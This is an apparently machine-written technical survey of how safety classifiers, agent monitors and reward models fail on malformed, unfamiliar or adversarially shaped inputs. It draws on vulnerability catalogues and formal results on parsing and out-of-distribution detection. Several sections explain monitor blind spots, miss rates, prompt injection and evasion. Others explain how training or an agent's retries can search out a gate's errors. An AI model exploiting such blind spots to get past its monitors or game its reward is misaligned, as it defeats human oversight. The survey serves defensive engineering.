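# Unvalidated inputs to the classifiers, monitors and reward models that gate AI systems

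## What the gates are and how inputs reach them

Companies rarely let their AI systems act unchecked. A chat service passes messages through a classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons or malware. A coding agent, a language model that runs commands on a computer, submits each risky command to a second model before running it. A laboratory that trains a language model uses another model to score the model's answers, and the scores determine which behaviour the training strengthens. Each of these checks is a gate, an AI component whose verdict determines whether to allow, flag or reward another system's input, output, action or training episode.

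Gates are machine-learning models too, and their developers train and test them on particular kinds of input. In live use they receive different inputs, such as text that is cut short, in the wrong field, in a language the developers never tested, or deliberately worded to get past the gate. A conventional program often stops with an error on such inputs, but a gate usually returns a verdict that looks the same as a sound one.

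### Three kinds of gate

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, labels text, images or whole exchanges as allowed or disallowed. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, describes the usual placement. An input guard screens the user's prompt before the main model receives it, and an output guard screens the reply before it reaches the user. Some products use only one. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs both the prompt and the reply through an ensemble of classifiers.

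Two measures of how well such a gate works are recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Because most traffic is harmless, even a small false-positive rate can mean many wrong flags. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. A gate with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 harmful messages and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless ones. This is why Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, treat it as a major result that Anthropic's newer classifiers flag 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation.

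A runtime monitor watches a running system and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback. In a vehicle, it might compare each camera frame with the scenes used to train the car's vision system, and slow the car when they differ too much. For a software agent, it checks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage monitor on the company's coding agent. A fast filter answers "block" or "allow", and a slower pass with written reasoning re-examines whatever the filter flags. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents and missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The dangerous set held only 52 actions, so the 17% figure is rough, but fewer wrong blocks typically come with more misses. Anthropic has since made this monitor the default for new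 sessions on its individual and team plans.

A reward model scores outputs, and the score steers training or the choice among candidate outputs. Developers often start by having people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. They then fit the reward model's score *r* so that σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)) predicts how likely people are to prefer answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ on prompt *x*, where σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the language model writes several answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. If four answers score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the training algorithm in one common scheme subtracts the average, 1, to get +2, 0, 0 and −2. It then changes the language model's weights to make the first answer more probable and the last less probable, in proportion to those numbers, and repeats this over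 many thousands of prompts. Many set-ups add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. No person looks at most of the answers, so an error in the score directly affects the weight updates. "Grader" is the broader term for any automated scorer in training, including language models that act as judges and programs that run tests on submitted code.

### The path of one message

Suppose a user types "How do I kill a frozen program on my laptop?" into a chat service. Several operations turn that message into a guard model's verdict, and each relies on an assumption that usually goes unchecked. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) documents these operations in unusual detail for one small Russian and English guard model.

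Besides the sentence, the raw event includes the earlier conversation, the operator's own instructions, and any file or web page that the service fetches to help with the answer. Some of this material may influence the main model without reaching the gate, although the operator assumes that the gate receives all of it. Oblakov and colleagues, for example, exclude from their threat model any instruction in a retrieved document that the guard never receives.

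Code then selects the fields that the gate will receive, on the assumption that they are enough to judge by. Anthropic gives its agent monitor the user's messages and the agent's commands, but strips out the agent's own prose and the results of its commands, because the prose could contain persuasive excuses and the results could contain planted instructions. This means that if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the monitor now also receives the state of the code repository before a destructive command, and a check on whether the destination of an upload is public or private. After these and related changes, its miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.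 Cunningham and colleagues found something similar on chat traffic. Their older system judged prompts and replies separately, and testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. A classifier that judged each reply together with its prompt had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate, though two events are weak evidence of a difference.

The next step is serialisation, in which a template turns the fields into a single string. The template of HiveTraceGuard-Pro puts a fixed policy text first, then the conversation with each turn labelled as the user's or the assistant's, then a line naming the turn to judge. The template does not check the labels, so if the application passes a reply under the user label, the model is instructed to judge it as a request. The template also drops any system message the application supplies, without raising an error. Oblakov and colleagues obtained all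 their main results on replies with the replies mislabelled as user turns. Labelling replies correctly on one English benchmark changed the score by less than one percentage point, but Russian replies have not been measured with the correct label, which deployments should use.

A tokeniser then splits the string into words and pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It accepts nearly any string, but the split depends on spelling, and the gate's developers assume that the spelling in live inputs resembles the spelling in the training data. Some gates first canonicalise the input, which means converting equivalent representations into one standard form. HiveTraceGuard-Pro doesn't canonicalise its inputs. It wrongly flagged 5.3% of about 450 harmless Russian requests, and 26.2% of the same requests when they were written as if typed with the keyboard set to the wrong language.

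The token sequence must also fit a length limit, and cutting it to fit assumes that the verdict doesn't depend on the part removed. For this guard, cutting from the right removes the message being judged, and cutting from the left removes the policy. Its published code therefore cuts nothing, and Oblakov and colleagues advise anyone who needs a limit to shorten the middle of the conversation. They verified that the model runs on inputs of up to 40,960 tokens. In one probe well beyond that length, it labelled a harmful request safe.

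In the forward pass, the model's layers turn the tokens into logits, which are raw scores for each possible next token. This guard uses the logits for the words "safe" and "unsafe" to compute P(unsafe) = σ(ℓ_unsafe − ℓ_safe). A guard's result can depend very little on the text it is meant to judge. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, tested a guard for replies on pairs in which the same prompt had one safe and one unsafe reply. The first version of their guard got only 13.9% of the pairs right, because it had learned to judge the prompt instead of the reply. In its training data, about 98% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well in training while making almost no use of the reply.

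Many guards write their verdict as text, which code must then parse. The models that Artificial Analysis compared used formats including compact JSON (a structured data format), harmful/unharmful labels and yes/no scores. *SentGuard* (2026), a guard for replies that arrive piece by piece, puts its verdict before its explanation so that the application can act sooner. The parser relies on the guard keeping to its format. Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 guards on 44 datasets, and in 81 of the 1,540 combinations they could score only part of the data, with up to 24.6% of the rows missing. They left rows without a usable verdict out of the published scores, but a live service has to handle such cases.

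A threshold turns the score into a decision. HiveTraceGuard-Pro uses 0.5. HaloGuard 2.0, which scores a reply token by token, stops it when one token reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the thresholds of their first test systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Such tuning assumes that future traffic resembles the sample, and the false-positive rate can change a lot when it doesn't. For the previous generation of Anthropic's classifiers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from one standard exam set and 26.05% on those from a harder one.

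Finally, the application acts on the verdict. Lenin and colleagues let it choose whether to stop the reply, replace the rest, or let the reply finish and send it to a reviewer. That choice depends on what the application assumes the verdict means. In the two-stage design of Cunningham and colleagues, a flag from the first classifier only sends the exchange to a stronger classifier. About 10% of traffic is flagged this way, so an application that refused every flagged exchange would be unusable.

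A reward model's input takes much the same route through template, tokeniser and length limit. The resulting score then goes into the weight update, often with no threshold and no application choosing how to act on it.

### The input contract and three ways to break it

These assumptions form the gate's input contract, the stated or implied conditions that an input must meet for the verdict to be trustworthy. They concern fields, format, length, language and origin. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's contract includes requirements that the input contain only user and assistant turns, be text only, be in Russian or English, be of a tested length, and have a single final turn rather than a long series of agent actions. Its developers documented most of these conditions, which is more than many do, but their published scoring code checks none of them.

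A malformed input breaks the contract in form because it is missing, cut off, wrongly encoded, wrongly structured, or has the wrong fields. For example, an update to a chat application renames a field, and the gate receives an empty string while the main model receives a question about baking bread.

An out-of-distribution input is well formed but unlike the data developers used to train and test the gate. For example, *Parallax* (2026), a paper on security for AI agents, reports results for a classifier trained on the text of prompt injections (instructions planted to hijack a model). The paper's test system applied this classifier to a software agent's ordinary actions, such as writing a file or sending an email. The classifier wrongly flagged 14 of 50 legitimate actions, with a confidence of 1.00.

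An adversarially shaped input is one that a person or an optimisation process built or selected to get a wrong verdict. For example, a seller might keep rewording an advert for garden chairs until a marketplace's spam filter accepts it.

The categories can overlap, since an attacker may send malformed text on purpose. Published catalogues divide these categories into many finer classes of defect. Gates also err on inputs that meet every condition. Lenin and colleagues list "kill the lights" among the harmless phrases that set off their guard, so the question about the frozen program might well trigger a false alarm too.

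### Why a gate rarely returns an error

A conventional parser has a grammar that defines which inputs are valid, and it can return "invalid". A neural network can't do this unless someone adds that option. It maps any sequence of tokens to numbers, and the usual final step spreads a total probability of 1 over the available labels. That step also discards how high or low the logits are overall. If the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" are 4 and 9, the formula above gives a probability of 0.993 for "unsafe". If they are −9 and −4, so that the model supports neither word strongly, the probability is still 0.993.

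*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that always returns at least one label for tasks such as naming the type of harm. It scores each label separately and returns every label that scores 0.5 or higher. If none does, it returns the highest-scoring one. HiveTraceGuard-Pro could in principle produce any of about 152,000 tokens, but its top choice was always "safe" or "unsafe" on 2,777 inputs from an English benchmark.

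Some gates can abstain, passing a case to a fallback instead of giving a verdict. *SentGuard*, for instance, has an "uncertain" label. However, that label is a learned output like the others, so the model may fail to use it on the very inputs its developers did not foresee.

When a gate gives no valid verdict, because it crashed or its answer would not parse, the surrounding system must still act. It fails open if it lets the case through and fails closed if it blocks it. Oblakov and colleagues note that in an outage, failing open lets all traffic pass and failing closed stops all of it. Both have drawbacks. In the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, an oversized file for a bot-detection model stopped traffic to many websites. A third option is to send the case to a slower judge. In *HydroJEV* (2026), a monitor for attacks and faults in water networks, every failed call goes to review rather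 than being counted as harmless. Anthropic's coding agent starts a session in manual approval when its automatic monitor is unavailable for that session.

Systems can also fail open by accident. Microsoft advises developers to check that the result from its content filter contains no error object. A program that skips this check and looks only for a "blocked" flag will treat content as having passed the filter even when the filter never ran. Neither failing open nor failing closed helps when a bad input gets a confident score, because the system accepts the score as valid and never triggers the fallback.

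### Errors that training seeks out

How much a gate's errors matter depends on how inputs reach them. Suppose a safety classifier wrongly passes one odd kind of phrasing that ordinary users produce once in ten million messages. Without an attacker, the error may rarely appear. An attacker will look for it, but the search takes effort. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the attacks that defeated the older system on every target question took an average of 27 hours to find, by the finders' own estimate.

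Training a language model against a reward model is a constant search for answers that the reward model scores too highly, even if nobody intends to exploit it. Suppose the reward model gives too high a score to answers that end with a confident summary. Some of the language model's answers will end that way by chance and score above average, so the update makes such endings more probable. The next batch then contains more of them, and the cycle repeats. The training algorithm cannot distinguish a deserved high score from a mistaken one. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates has the same effect on a smaller scale. If 100 answers are equally good, the one chosen is the one whose score has the largest error in its favour.

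An agent can also end up searching for a runtime monitor's errors. When Anthropic's monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may try another way, which amounts to a short search with feedback. Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around the block, and brings in a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If a developer used the monitor's verdicts as a training signal, the monitor would become a grader, and training would become a search for its errors as well.

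## Catalogues and surveys: the classes of input defect

To find a fault, an engineer needs to know which step on the input's path went wrong and how the gate reacts. The division into malformed, out-of-distribution and adversarially shaped inputs gives little help with this, so the table below sorts defects by the failed step and the gate's reaction. It combines mistakes from official catalogues with ones that developers of guard models have reported.

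| Class of defect | Where it arises | What the gate then does |
|---|---|---|
| Absent input | The application passes an empty field or never calls the gate | Judges the surrounding template text alone, or gives no verdict |
| Incomplete input | Field selection omits context, or the length limit cuts text | Gives a verdict on whatever remains |
| Wrong fields | Field selection or serialisation adds text that the gate should not receive, or puts text in the wrong place | Judges the wrong text, or lets extra text influence the verdict |
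| Unparseable input or verdict | A file will not decode, or the gate's written answer breaks the agreed format | Leaves the application without a usable verdict |
| Mismatch of encoding, tokeniser or template | Serialisation and tokenisation | Judges different text from the text the guarded model receives, or text in a form unlike its training data |
| Dilution | A long input in which little of the text matters | May overlook the part that matters |
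| Out-of-distribution content | The raw event, such as a message in an untested language | Returns a verdict with no evidence that it is reliable, often with high confidence |
| Adversarial shaping | The raw event, or the training loop | Returns the wrong verdict that the attacker or optimiser was searching for |
| Corrupted features or configuration | Thresholds, policy text, data files or model versions | Errs on many inputs at once, or crashes |

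Ordinary code can detect many of these defects without judging content. It can check for an empty field, text over the length limit, a wrong label on the final turn, or a verdict that is not one of the permitted words. No such test exists for dilution, out-of-distribution content or adversarial shaping, because such an input can satisfy every formal condition.

Repairing one defect can introduce another. Suppose a user pastes a 60-page lease into a chat service whose gate accepts a much shorter text than the main model does. If the application cuts the lease to fit, the gate's input is incomplete. If the developers raise the gate's limit instead, the one sentence that matters becomes a tiny share of its input. The classes of defect are also hard to tell apart in practice. For example, HiveTraceGuard-Pro's error on an overlong input could come from dilution or from the unfamiliar length.

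A mismatch between components can be hard to notice. If a gate's code reads a modern text file with an older character encoding, "café" becomes "cafÃ©". The main model then answers a question about a café, while the gate judges a string that rarely occurs in its training data. Some mismatches do little damage, as with HiveTraceGuard-Pro's mislabelled turns in English, but developers can only know this by measuring the effect.

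Extra text can be as harmful as missing text. Anthropic's coding monitor is not shown the agent's own prose, which may contain persuasive excuses. If a software update restored that prose to the monitor's input, every input would still be well formed and the monitor would keep returning verdicts. The same problem arises if a grader meant to judge only a model's answer also receives its chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before answering.

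A missing verdict can cause training to reward a failed answer. When a verdict is missing, a live service can block the case or send it to a person, but a training run usually needs a number, and a programmer may choose 0 as a neutral default. Suppose a language model's three real attempts at a hard problem score −1, −1 and −2, and a fourth answer comes back empty and gets the default of 0. The average is −1, so an algorithm that subtracts the average gives the empty answer +1, and training makes empty answers more likely. Leaving the failed case out of the update avoids this.

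An empty field spoils one verdict, but a configuration fault such as a wrong threshold or a damaged data file can affect every verdict, as the oversized file did in the Cloudflare outage.

### The Common Weakness Enumeration

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of mistakes in software and hardware that can become vulnerabilities. The broadest relevant entry, *CWE-20*, covers improper input validation, where a product fails to check that its input has the properties needed for safe processing. Those properties include length, syntax, type, and consistency between data and the information that describes it. The entry's advice to developers includes checking for missing and extra inputs. Together, these checks address most of the malformed inputs in the table above.

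Equivalence, another property on the list, means that code should treat equivalent inputs alike. HiveTraceGuard-Pro failed to do this with Russian requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout.

Several of the remedies in CWE-20 apply to gates. When an application combines data from several sources, MITRE advises validating the combination, because pieces that pass individually may fail together. Anthropic's newer classifiers apply the same principle by evaluating a reply together with its prompt. MITRE also advises decoding and canonicalising an input before checking it, and not decoding it again afterwards, since a second decoding can reintroduce dangerous content unchecked. Repeating the canonicalisation until nothing changes would prevent this, but MITRE warns that it may alter legitimate inputs. For instance, a programmer who asks a chat service what an encoded string means needs the string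 to stay encoded.

The entry's main rule is to accept only inputs that conform to a specification. For a field that should contain a colour, "boat" is a well-formed word but an invalid input. Developers can apply this rule to the outer form of a gate's input, such as the permitted roles and the number of turns, but not to the message inside, because nobody can specify every acceptable question. They can only search free text for bad content, as a safety classifier does, and MITRE advises against relying on such a search alone because it is likely to miss something.

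CWE-20 describes the consequences of poor validation in terms of an attacker who crashes a program, reads confidential data or runs unauthorised code. An update that accidentally renames a field fits the definition but none of these consequences. MITRE also discourages using the entry to label real vulnerabilities, and in one version cautions that "input validation" has very different meanings in different classification schemes.

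MITRE's 2018 entry *CWE-1039* applies more directly to AI gates. It covers products that use machine learning for recognition and do not properly handle inputs modified or constructed to make them recognise the wrong thing. Its examples include altered road signs and prompts that make a chatbot break its safety rules. The entry lists bypass of a protection mechanism as a consequence when the recogniser is part of that mechanism.

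Two of its remedies suit gates particularly well. A system can estimate its own confidence and abstain when that confidence is abnormally high or low, handing the case to a person or to fallback software. It can also return coarser outputs, such as "blocked" or "allowed" instead of a score of 0.48, so that attackers learn less from each attempt.

CWE-1039 mentions unfamiliar inputs only in a detection method, which checks that inputs are statistically within the distribution of the training and test data. The definition does not cover an innocent user who writes in an untested dialect, because nobody shaped the message to mislead the gate. The wording could perhaps be read to cover an answer that training selected because a reward model overrates it, but the entry discusses only attackers.

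MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers applications that build prompts from outside data so that the language model cannot distinguish the user's text from the developer's instructions. One of its examples is an application that explains the difference between two CWE entries. A user adds an instruction after an entry number, and the model follows it. The fix is a pattern check that accepts only "CWE-" followed by digits. This works because entry numbers, unlike ordinary chat messages, have a fixed form.

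The same entry recommends guardrails, which it describes as external components that monitor and moderate the output. However, many guardrails, including HiveTraceGuard-Pro, are language models that receive outside text inside a prompt, so they can have the same weakness they are supposed to mitigate. The entry does not discuss this possibility.

In April 2026 MITRE added *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a list of 17 of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses. Thirteen are general software weaknesses such as missing authorisation. One of those, CWE-116, describes a structured message that loses its intended structure on the way to another component, which matches many template faults. The four AI-specific entries are CWE-1039, CWE-1427, CWE-1426 on unvalidated output from generative models, and CWE-1434 on settings that make a generative model err too often. The list covers prompt injection,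 but it omits CWE-20 and has no entry devoted to empty or truncated inputs.

According to a note attached to the list, it is still difficult to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses they exploit. This matters for accidental defects, such as a renamed field, because they are weaknesses without an attack and so have no category in a catalogue organised around attacks.

### The NIST taxonomy of attacks

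*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The entries most relevant to gates are evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to get a wrong prediction, and prompt injection. In the indirect form, a third party plants instructions in a web page or document that the model later processes.

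Some of the planted instructions that Vassilev and colleagues describe can produce the same symptoms as accidental defects, such as a network fault or a careless update. They can make a model return an empty output, replace letters with look-alikes so that later calls between programs fail, or perform a long task before answering. Researchers demonstrated these effects on generative systems in general. A guard model that writes its verdict as text would plausibly be vulnerable too, and the application would then have to handle an empty, garbled or late verdict.

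Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in design and implementation cause failures outside adversarial use, but place those flaws beyond the scope of their report. In discussing how to detect attacks, they note that adversarial inputs may come from the same distribution as the training data or from outside it. A detector of out-of-distribution inputs would therefore miss some attacks even if it worked perfectly.

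| Class of defect | Coverage in the CWE entries above | Coverage in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Absent or incomplete input | CWE-20: missing inputs, wrong length | Only where an attacker causes an empty output |
| Wrong fields | CWE-20: extra inputs, inconsistent fields; CWE-116: lost structure | No entry in the index |
| Unparseable input or verdict | CWE-20: syntax; CWE-1426, loosely | Only where an attacker disrupts the output format |
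| Mismatch between components | CWE-20: character encodings; CWE-116: lost structure | Only where an attacker substitutes characters |
| Dilution | No entry | No entry in the index |
| Out-of-distribution content | CWE-1039, as a detection method | Discussed as a difficulty in detecting attacks |
| Adversarial shaping | CWE-1039 and CWE-1427 | Evasion and prompt injection |
| Corrupted features or configuration | CWE-1434: settings of generative models | Only deliberate tampering, such as model poisoning |

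The largest gap is inputs that are well formed and harmless but unsuitable for the gate. CWE-20 covers accidentally malformed inputs reasonably well, and both catalogues cover attacks. Neither has a separate class for long but harmless documents, or for ordinary messages in a language the gate's developers never tested.

### Existence and frequency

A catalogue entry can establish that a class of defect exists, but not how often it occurs. A single case is enough to establish existence, and CWE-1039 lists only one, a biometric login that accepted spoofed data. MITRE marks the prevalence of both CWE-1039 and CWE-1427 in AI technology as undetermined. It adds that the part of the catalogue containing CWE-1039 lacks detailed coverage, perhaps because security researchers have done little work on classifying such weaknesses.

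The counts in vulnerability databases are not rates either. The database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 vulnerabilities that refer to CWE-1427. In one, users could get a chat assistant to disclose its hidden instructions. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many applications researchers had examined and how many were sound. The count also depends on labelling, since a reporter may file the same mistake under a more general entry such as command injection. Accidental defects are likely to be missing altogether, because if a gate approves empty strings for a month and nobody exploits it, there may be nothing to report.

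### What practitioners monitor

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) surveyed monitoring practice in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a multivocal review, meaning one that includes blogs, white papers and tool documentation as well as academic papers. They searched six databases and found 9,147 items, or 8,365 after removing duplicates. They cut these to 322 by reading titles and abstracts, then added 109 candidates by following citations in both directions. After reading the full texts, they kept 100 formal publications and 36 items of grey literature, their term for everything else.

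The review by Naveed and colleagues describes practice around conventional machine-learning systems. It excludes work on monitoring large language models and other foundation models, so it doesn't cover guard models built on them. It also excludes papers that only present a technique for detecting drift or out-of-distribution data, so it doesn't show how well those detectors work.

Model performance, data drift and anomalies get the most attention. Data drift, a change in the distribution of inputs since training, makes up 18% of the monitored aspects in the formal literature and 26% in the grey literature. Novel inputs, data-quality problems, pipeline failures and attacks each make up 5% or less of the reasons that sources give for monitoring. In the review's tables, 19 sources compare input distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Nine track the share of missing values, two the rate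 of invalid formats, and only one the share of missing records. Three track failed responses and timeouts, the cases in which an application has to fail open or closed.

These counts may understate what companies do. A check for an empty field takes a line or two of code, and few people would write a paper about it. Naveed and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why academic papers rarely mention logging.

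Drift tests compare whole populations of inputs, so they easily miss rare defects when they are the only check. Suppose one message in 1,000 reaches a gate empty, and a monitor applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to message length. The test statistic is the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, here those of the reference sample and live traffic. If *F* is the distribution of normal lengths and *G* that of the faulty messages, live traffic follows 0.999*F* + 0.001*G*. This differs from *F* by 0.001 × |*G* − *F*|, which is at most 0.001. At the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about 3.7 million messages in each sample before a difference that small counts as significant, whereas a length check catches the first empty message.

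Performance monitoring is difficult for a different reason, since it usually needs the correct answers. For a safety classifier, someone has to decide whether each message in a sample was harmful. Nearly half of the sources Naveed and colleagues reviewed propose methods that do not need such labels. Some of these methods track the model's confidence, and others compare its predictions with those of a second model. Confidence is a poor substitute for labels when a gate is confident in its errors, as the prompt-injection classifier in *Parallax* was. A second model helps only if it does not make the same errors as the first.

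There is little evidence that these proposals work in live systems. About 53% of the sources tested their proposals in laboratory experiments, simulations or academic case studies, and another 24% offered no evaluation beyond a small example or an argument. Only 18 of the 136 sources involved industrial evaluation, a category that includes surveys of practitioners, and these concentrated on model performance, drift and data quality. Nearly 70% of the grey literature reported no limitations, compared with 32% of the formal literature. Much of the grey literature describes monitoring tools, often in material written by the companies that sell them.

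Naveed and colleagues also found no systematic method in common use for deciding what to monitor. Practitioners typically rely on past incidents, intuition, or trial and error. That approach suits faults that cause visible trouble, such as a crash or a sudden rise in blocked messages, but it is much less likely to reveal that a gate has been receiving truncated text for months and returning verdicts that look normal.

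## Formal results: what checking an input can guarantee

A proof can cover untested inputs, but only when the gate meets the proof's assumptions. The strongest guarantees concern the form of an input and come from formal language theory, the branch of computer science that defines which strings of symbols a program should accept.

### Grammars and parsers

*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) argues that a program should check its whole input against a grammar before acting on any part of it, an approach known as language-theoretic security. A grammar is a finite list of rules that generates a set of strings, called a language, and a parser is a program that checks whether a string belongs to that language. The parser should be sound, accepting only strings in the language, and complete, accepting all of them. It should also finish on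 every input, because an attacker could otherwise stall the system.

A small grammar for a chat service's gate might require one or more turns, each with some text and a role of "user" or "assistant". A sound parser for this grammar guarantees that the gate never receives a renamed field. The parser would reject a system message with an error that an engineer can notice, whereas HiveTraceGuard-Pro's template silently drops the message.

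Checking only part of an input gives no such guarantee. A program that searches a guard's written answer for the word "safe" also finds it inside "unsafe". A parser that requires the entire answer to be either "safe" or "unsafe" avoids this mistake, and it returns an error for "probably safe". The parser must also be powerful enough for its grammar. Regular expressions, the search patterns often used for such checks, cannot verify that brackets match when there is no limit on how deeply they can be nested, because these expressions correspond to machines with a fixed amount of memory. Sassaman and colleagues found four rules in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, where this limit matters, although the developers of one checker for database queries had thought it would not matter in practice.

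Grammars work well for structured records because people can write down what a valid record looks like. If an agent submits a payment, a grammar can guarantee that the amount is a positive number and that the account number has the right length, but not that the user wanted to pay that account. Free text is even harder to check. "Please delete the old backups" is a routine request if newer backups exist, but a disastrous one if they don't. The string is the same in both cases, so no set of strings can include the harmless request and exclude the harmful one. Adding the context to the string removes that obstacle, but developers still can't write the full specification that MITRE's main rule would require. They train classifiers instead, which have no guarantee of soundness or completeness.

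A second problem, called a parser differential, arises when two components read the same bytes differently. If a sender encodes a message *M* as *E*(*M*) and a receiver decodes it with *D*, a differential occurs when *D*(*E*(*M*)) ≠ *M*. Sassaman and colleagues describe one in the certificates that prove a website's identity. The authority that signed a certificate read the site's full name, but some browsers stopped at a character they treated as the end of the text, so they accepted the certificate as proof of a different site's identity.

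A gate and the model it guards also read the same message separately. Sassaman and colleagues cite a theorem that, for grammars beyond the fairly simple deterministic context-free class, no algorithm can decide in every case whether two of them define the same language. They conclude that adding a monitor to a vulnerable system is not a viable solution, because the monitor would have to reproduce the system's reading of its input.

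That conclusion is too strong for AI gates. A gate that misreads some messages can still stop many harmful ones. The theorem also concerns strings of unlimited length, while a gate with a length limit has a finite, though enormous, number of possible inputs. More importantly, the theorem assumes a grammar, and none exists here. A neural network produces no parse that an engineer could compare with another network's. Engineers can still prevent the two components from parsing a message's outer form differently by parsing it once and passing both the same record. Sassaman and colleagues similarly recommend that a checker for database inputs use the database's own grammar. Even with a shared record, the two networks may interpret the text inside it differently.

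### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Developers can check the text itself with a statistical test instead of a grammar. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how typical an input is and flags the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Three common scores use numbers that a classifier already produces in its forward pass.

The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, the probability that the classifier gives to its top label. If ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K are the logits for *K* labels, the score is

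max_k exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j),

and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. It fails whenever the classifier is confident about something it has never seen, as the classifier in *Parallax* was about ordinary agent actions.

The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. In its basic form it is

*E*(*x*) = −log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k),

and a high value suggests an unfamiliar input. Logits of 4 and 9 have an energy of −9.01, while logits of −9 and −4, which give the same top probability, have an energy of 3.99. However, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the usual training loss unchanged. Ordinary training therefore does not force the level to be low on unfamiliar inputs.

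The Mahalanobis distance uses the list of numbers *h*(*x*) from one of the network's inner layers. Developers compute the average list μ_k for each class in the training data and a shared covariance matrix *C*, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The squared distance to the nearest class is

min_k (*h*(*x*) − μ_k)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − μ_k).

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the average, relative to the normal spread. Suppose each input is described by two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input that differs from the average by 5 units in only the first number has a squared distance of 25. The same difference in only the second number gives 0.25. The method works best when each class forms a single cluster around its average. A safety classifier's "harmless" class contains recipes, tax questions and poems, so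 its average may lie far from any real message.

Researchers often compare detectors by FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. If *s* is a score that is higher for familiar inputs, and τ is the threshold for which *P*(*s* ≥ τ) = 0.95 on familiar inputs, then FPR95 is *P*(*s* ≥ τ) on unfamiliar ones. The name can mislead because "positive" here means "familiar", so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector wrongly accepts.

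A detector with a good FPR95 may still be of little use to a busy service. Accepting 95% of familiar inputs means flagging 5% of them, a hundred times the share of traffic that Anthropic's newer classifiers flag. To match the classifiers' rate, the detector would need a more permissive threshold, so it would miss more unfamiliar inputs than its FPR95 suggests. FPR95 also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers chose, since random characters are usually much easier to detect than an unfamiliar dialect.

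### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when enough training data can make a detector reliable. The difficulty is that the detector trains only on familiar examples. In use it receives a mixture

*D* = (1 − π)*D*_in + π*D*_out,

where *D*_in is the distribution of familiar inputs, *D*_out is the distribution of unfamiliar ones, and π is their unknown share. The detector should give each familiar input its correct label and each unfamiliar input the extra label "unfamiliar". Its risk *R*_D(*h*) is the average loss of detector *h* on this mixture.

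Let *H* be the family of detectors that training can produce, and 𝒟 the collection of mixtures that the detector might face. Detection is learnable if there is a training method *A* such that, for every *D* in 𝒟,

𝔼[*R*_D(*A*(*S*)) − inf_{h∈H} *R*_D(*h*)] ≤ ε(*n*), with ε(*n*) → 0 as *n* grows.

Here *S* is a sample of *n* familiar examples, 𝔼 is the average over such samples, and "inf" is the lowest risk that any detector in the family can approach. In words, familiar data alone must be enough to get as close as desired to the best detector in the family, whichever unfamiliar inputs appear.

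The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), gives a condition that any learnable case must satisfy. For every share α of unfamiliar inputs,

inf *R*^α = (1 − α) inf *R*^in + α inf *R*^out,

where *R*^in and *R*^out are the risks on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and *R*^α is their weighted average. A single detector must therefore be able to do about as well on each group as the best specialist for that group.

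This condition can fail when the groups overlap. Suppose the message "thanks" occurs in both. A detector that makes no errors on familiar inputs must accept it, and one that makes no errors on unfamiliar inputs must reject it. If the family contains both detectors, the right-hand side is 0, but the left-hand side is above 0 because no single detector can both accept and reject the message. The best compromise depends on π and *D*_out, and the training data contain no information about either. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable over the collection of all possible mixtures, for any family that can divide the inputs in more than one way.

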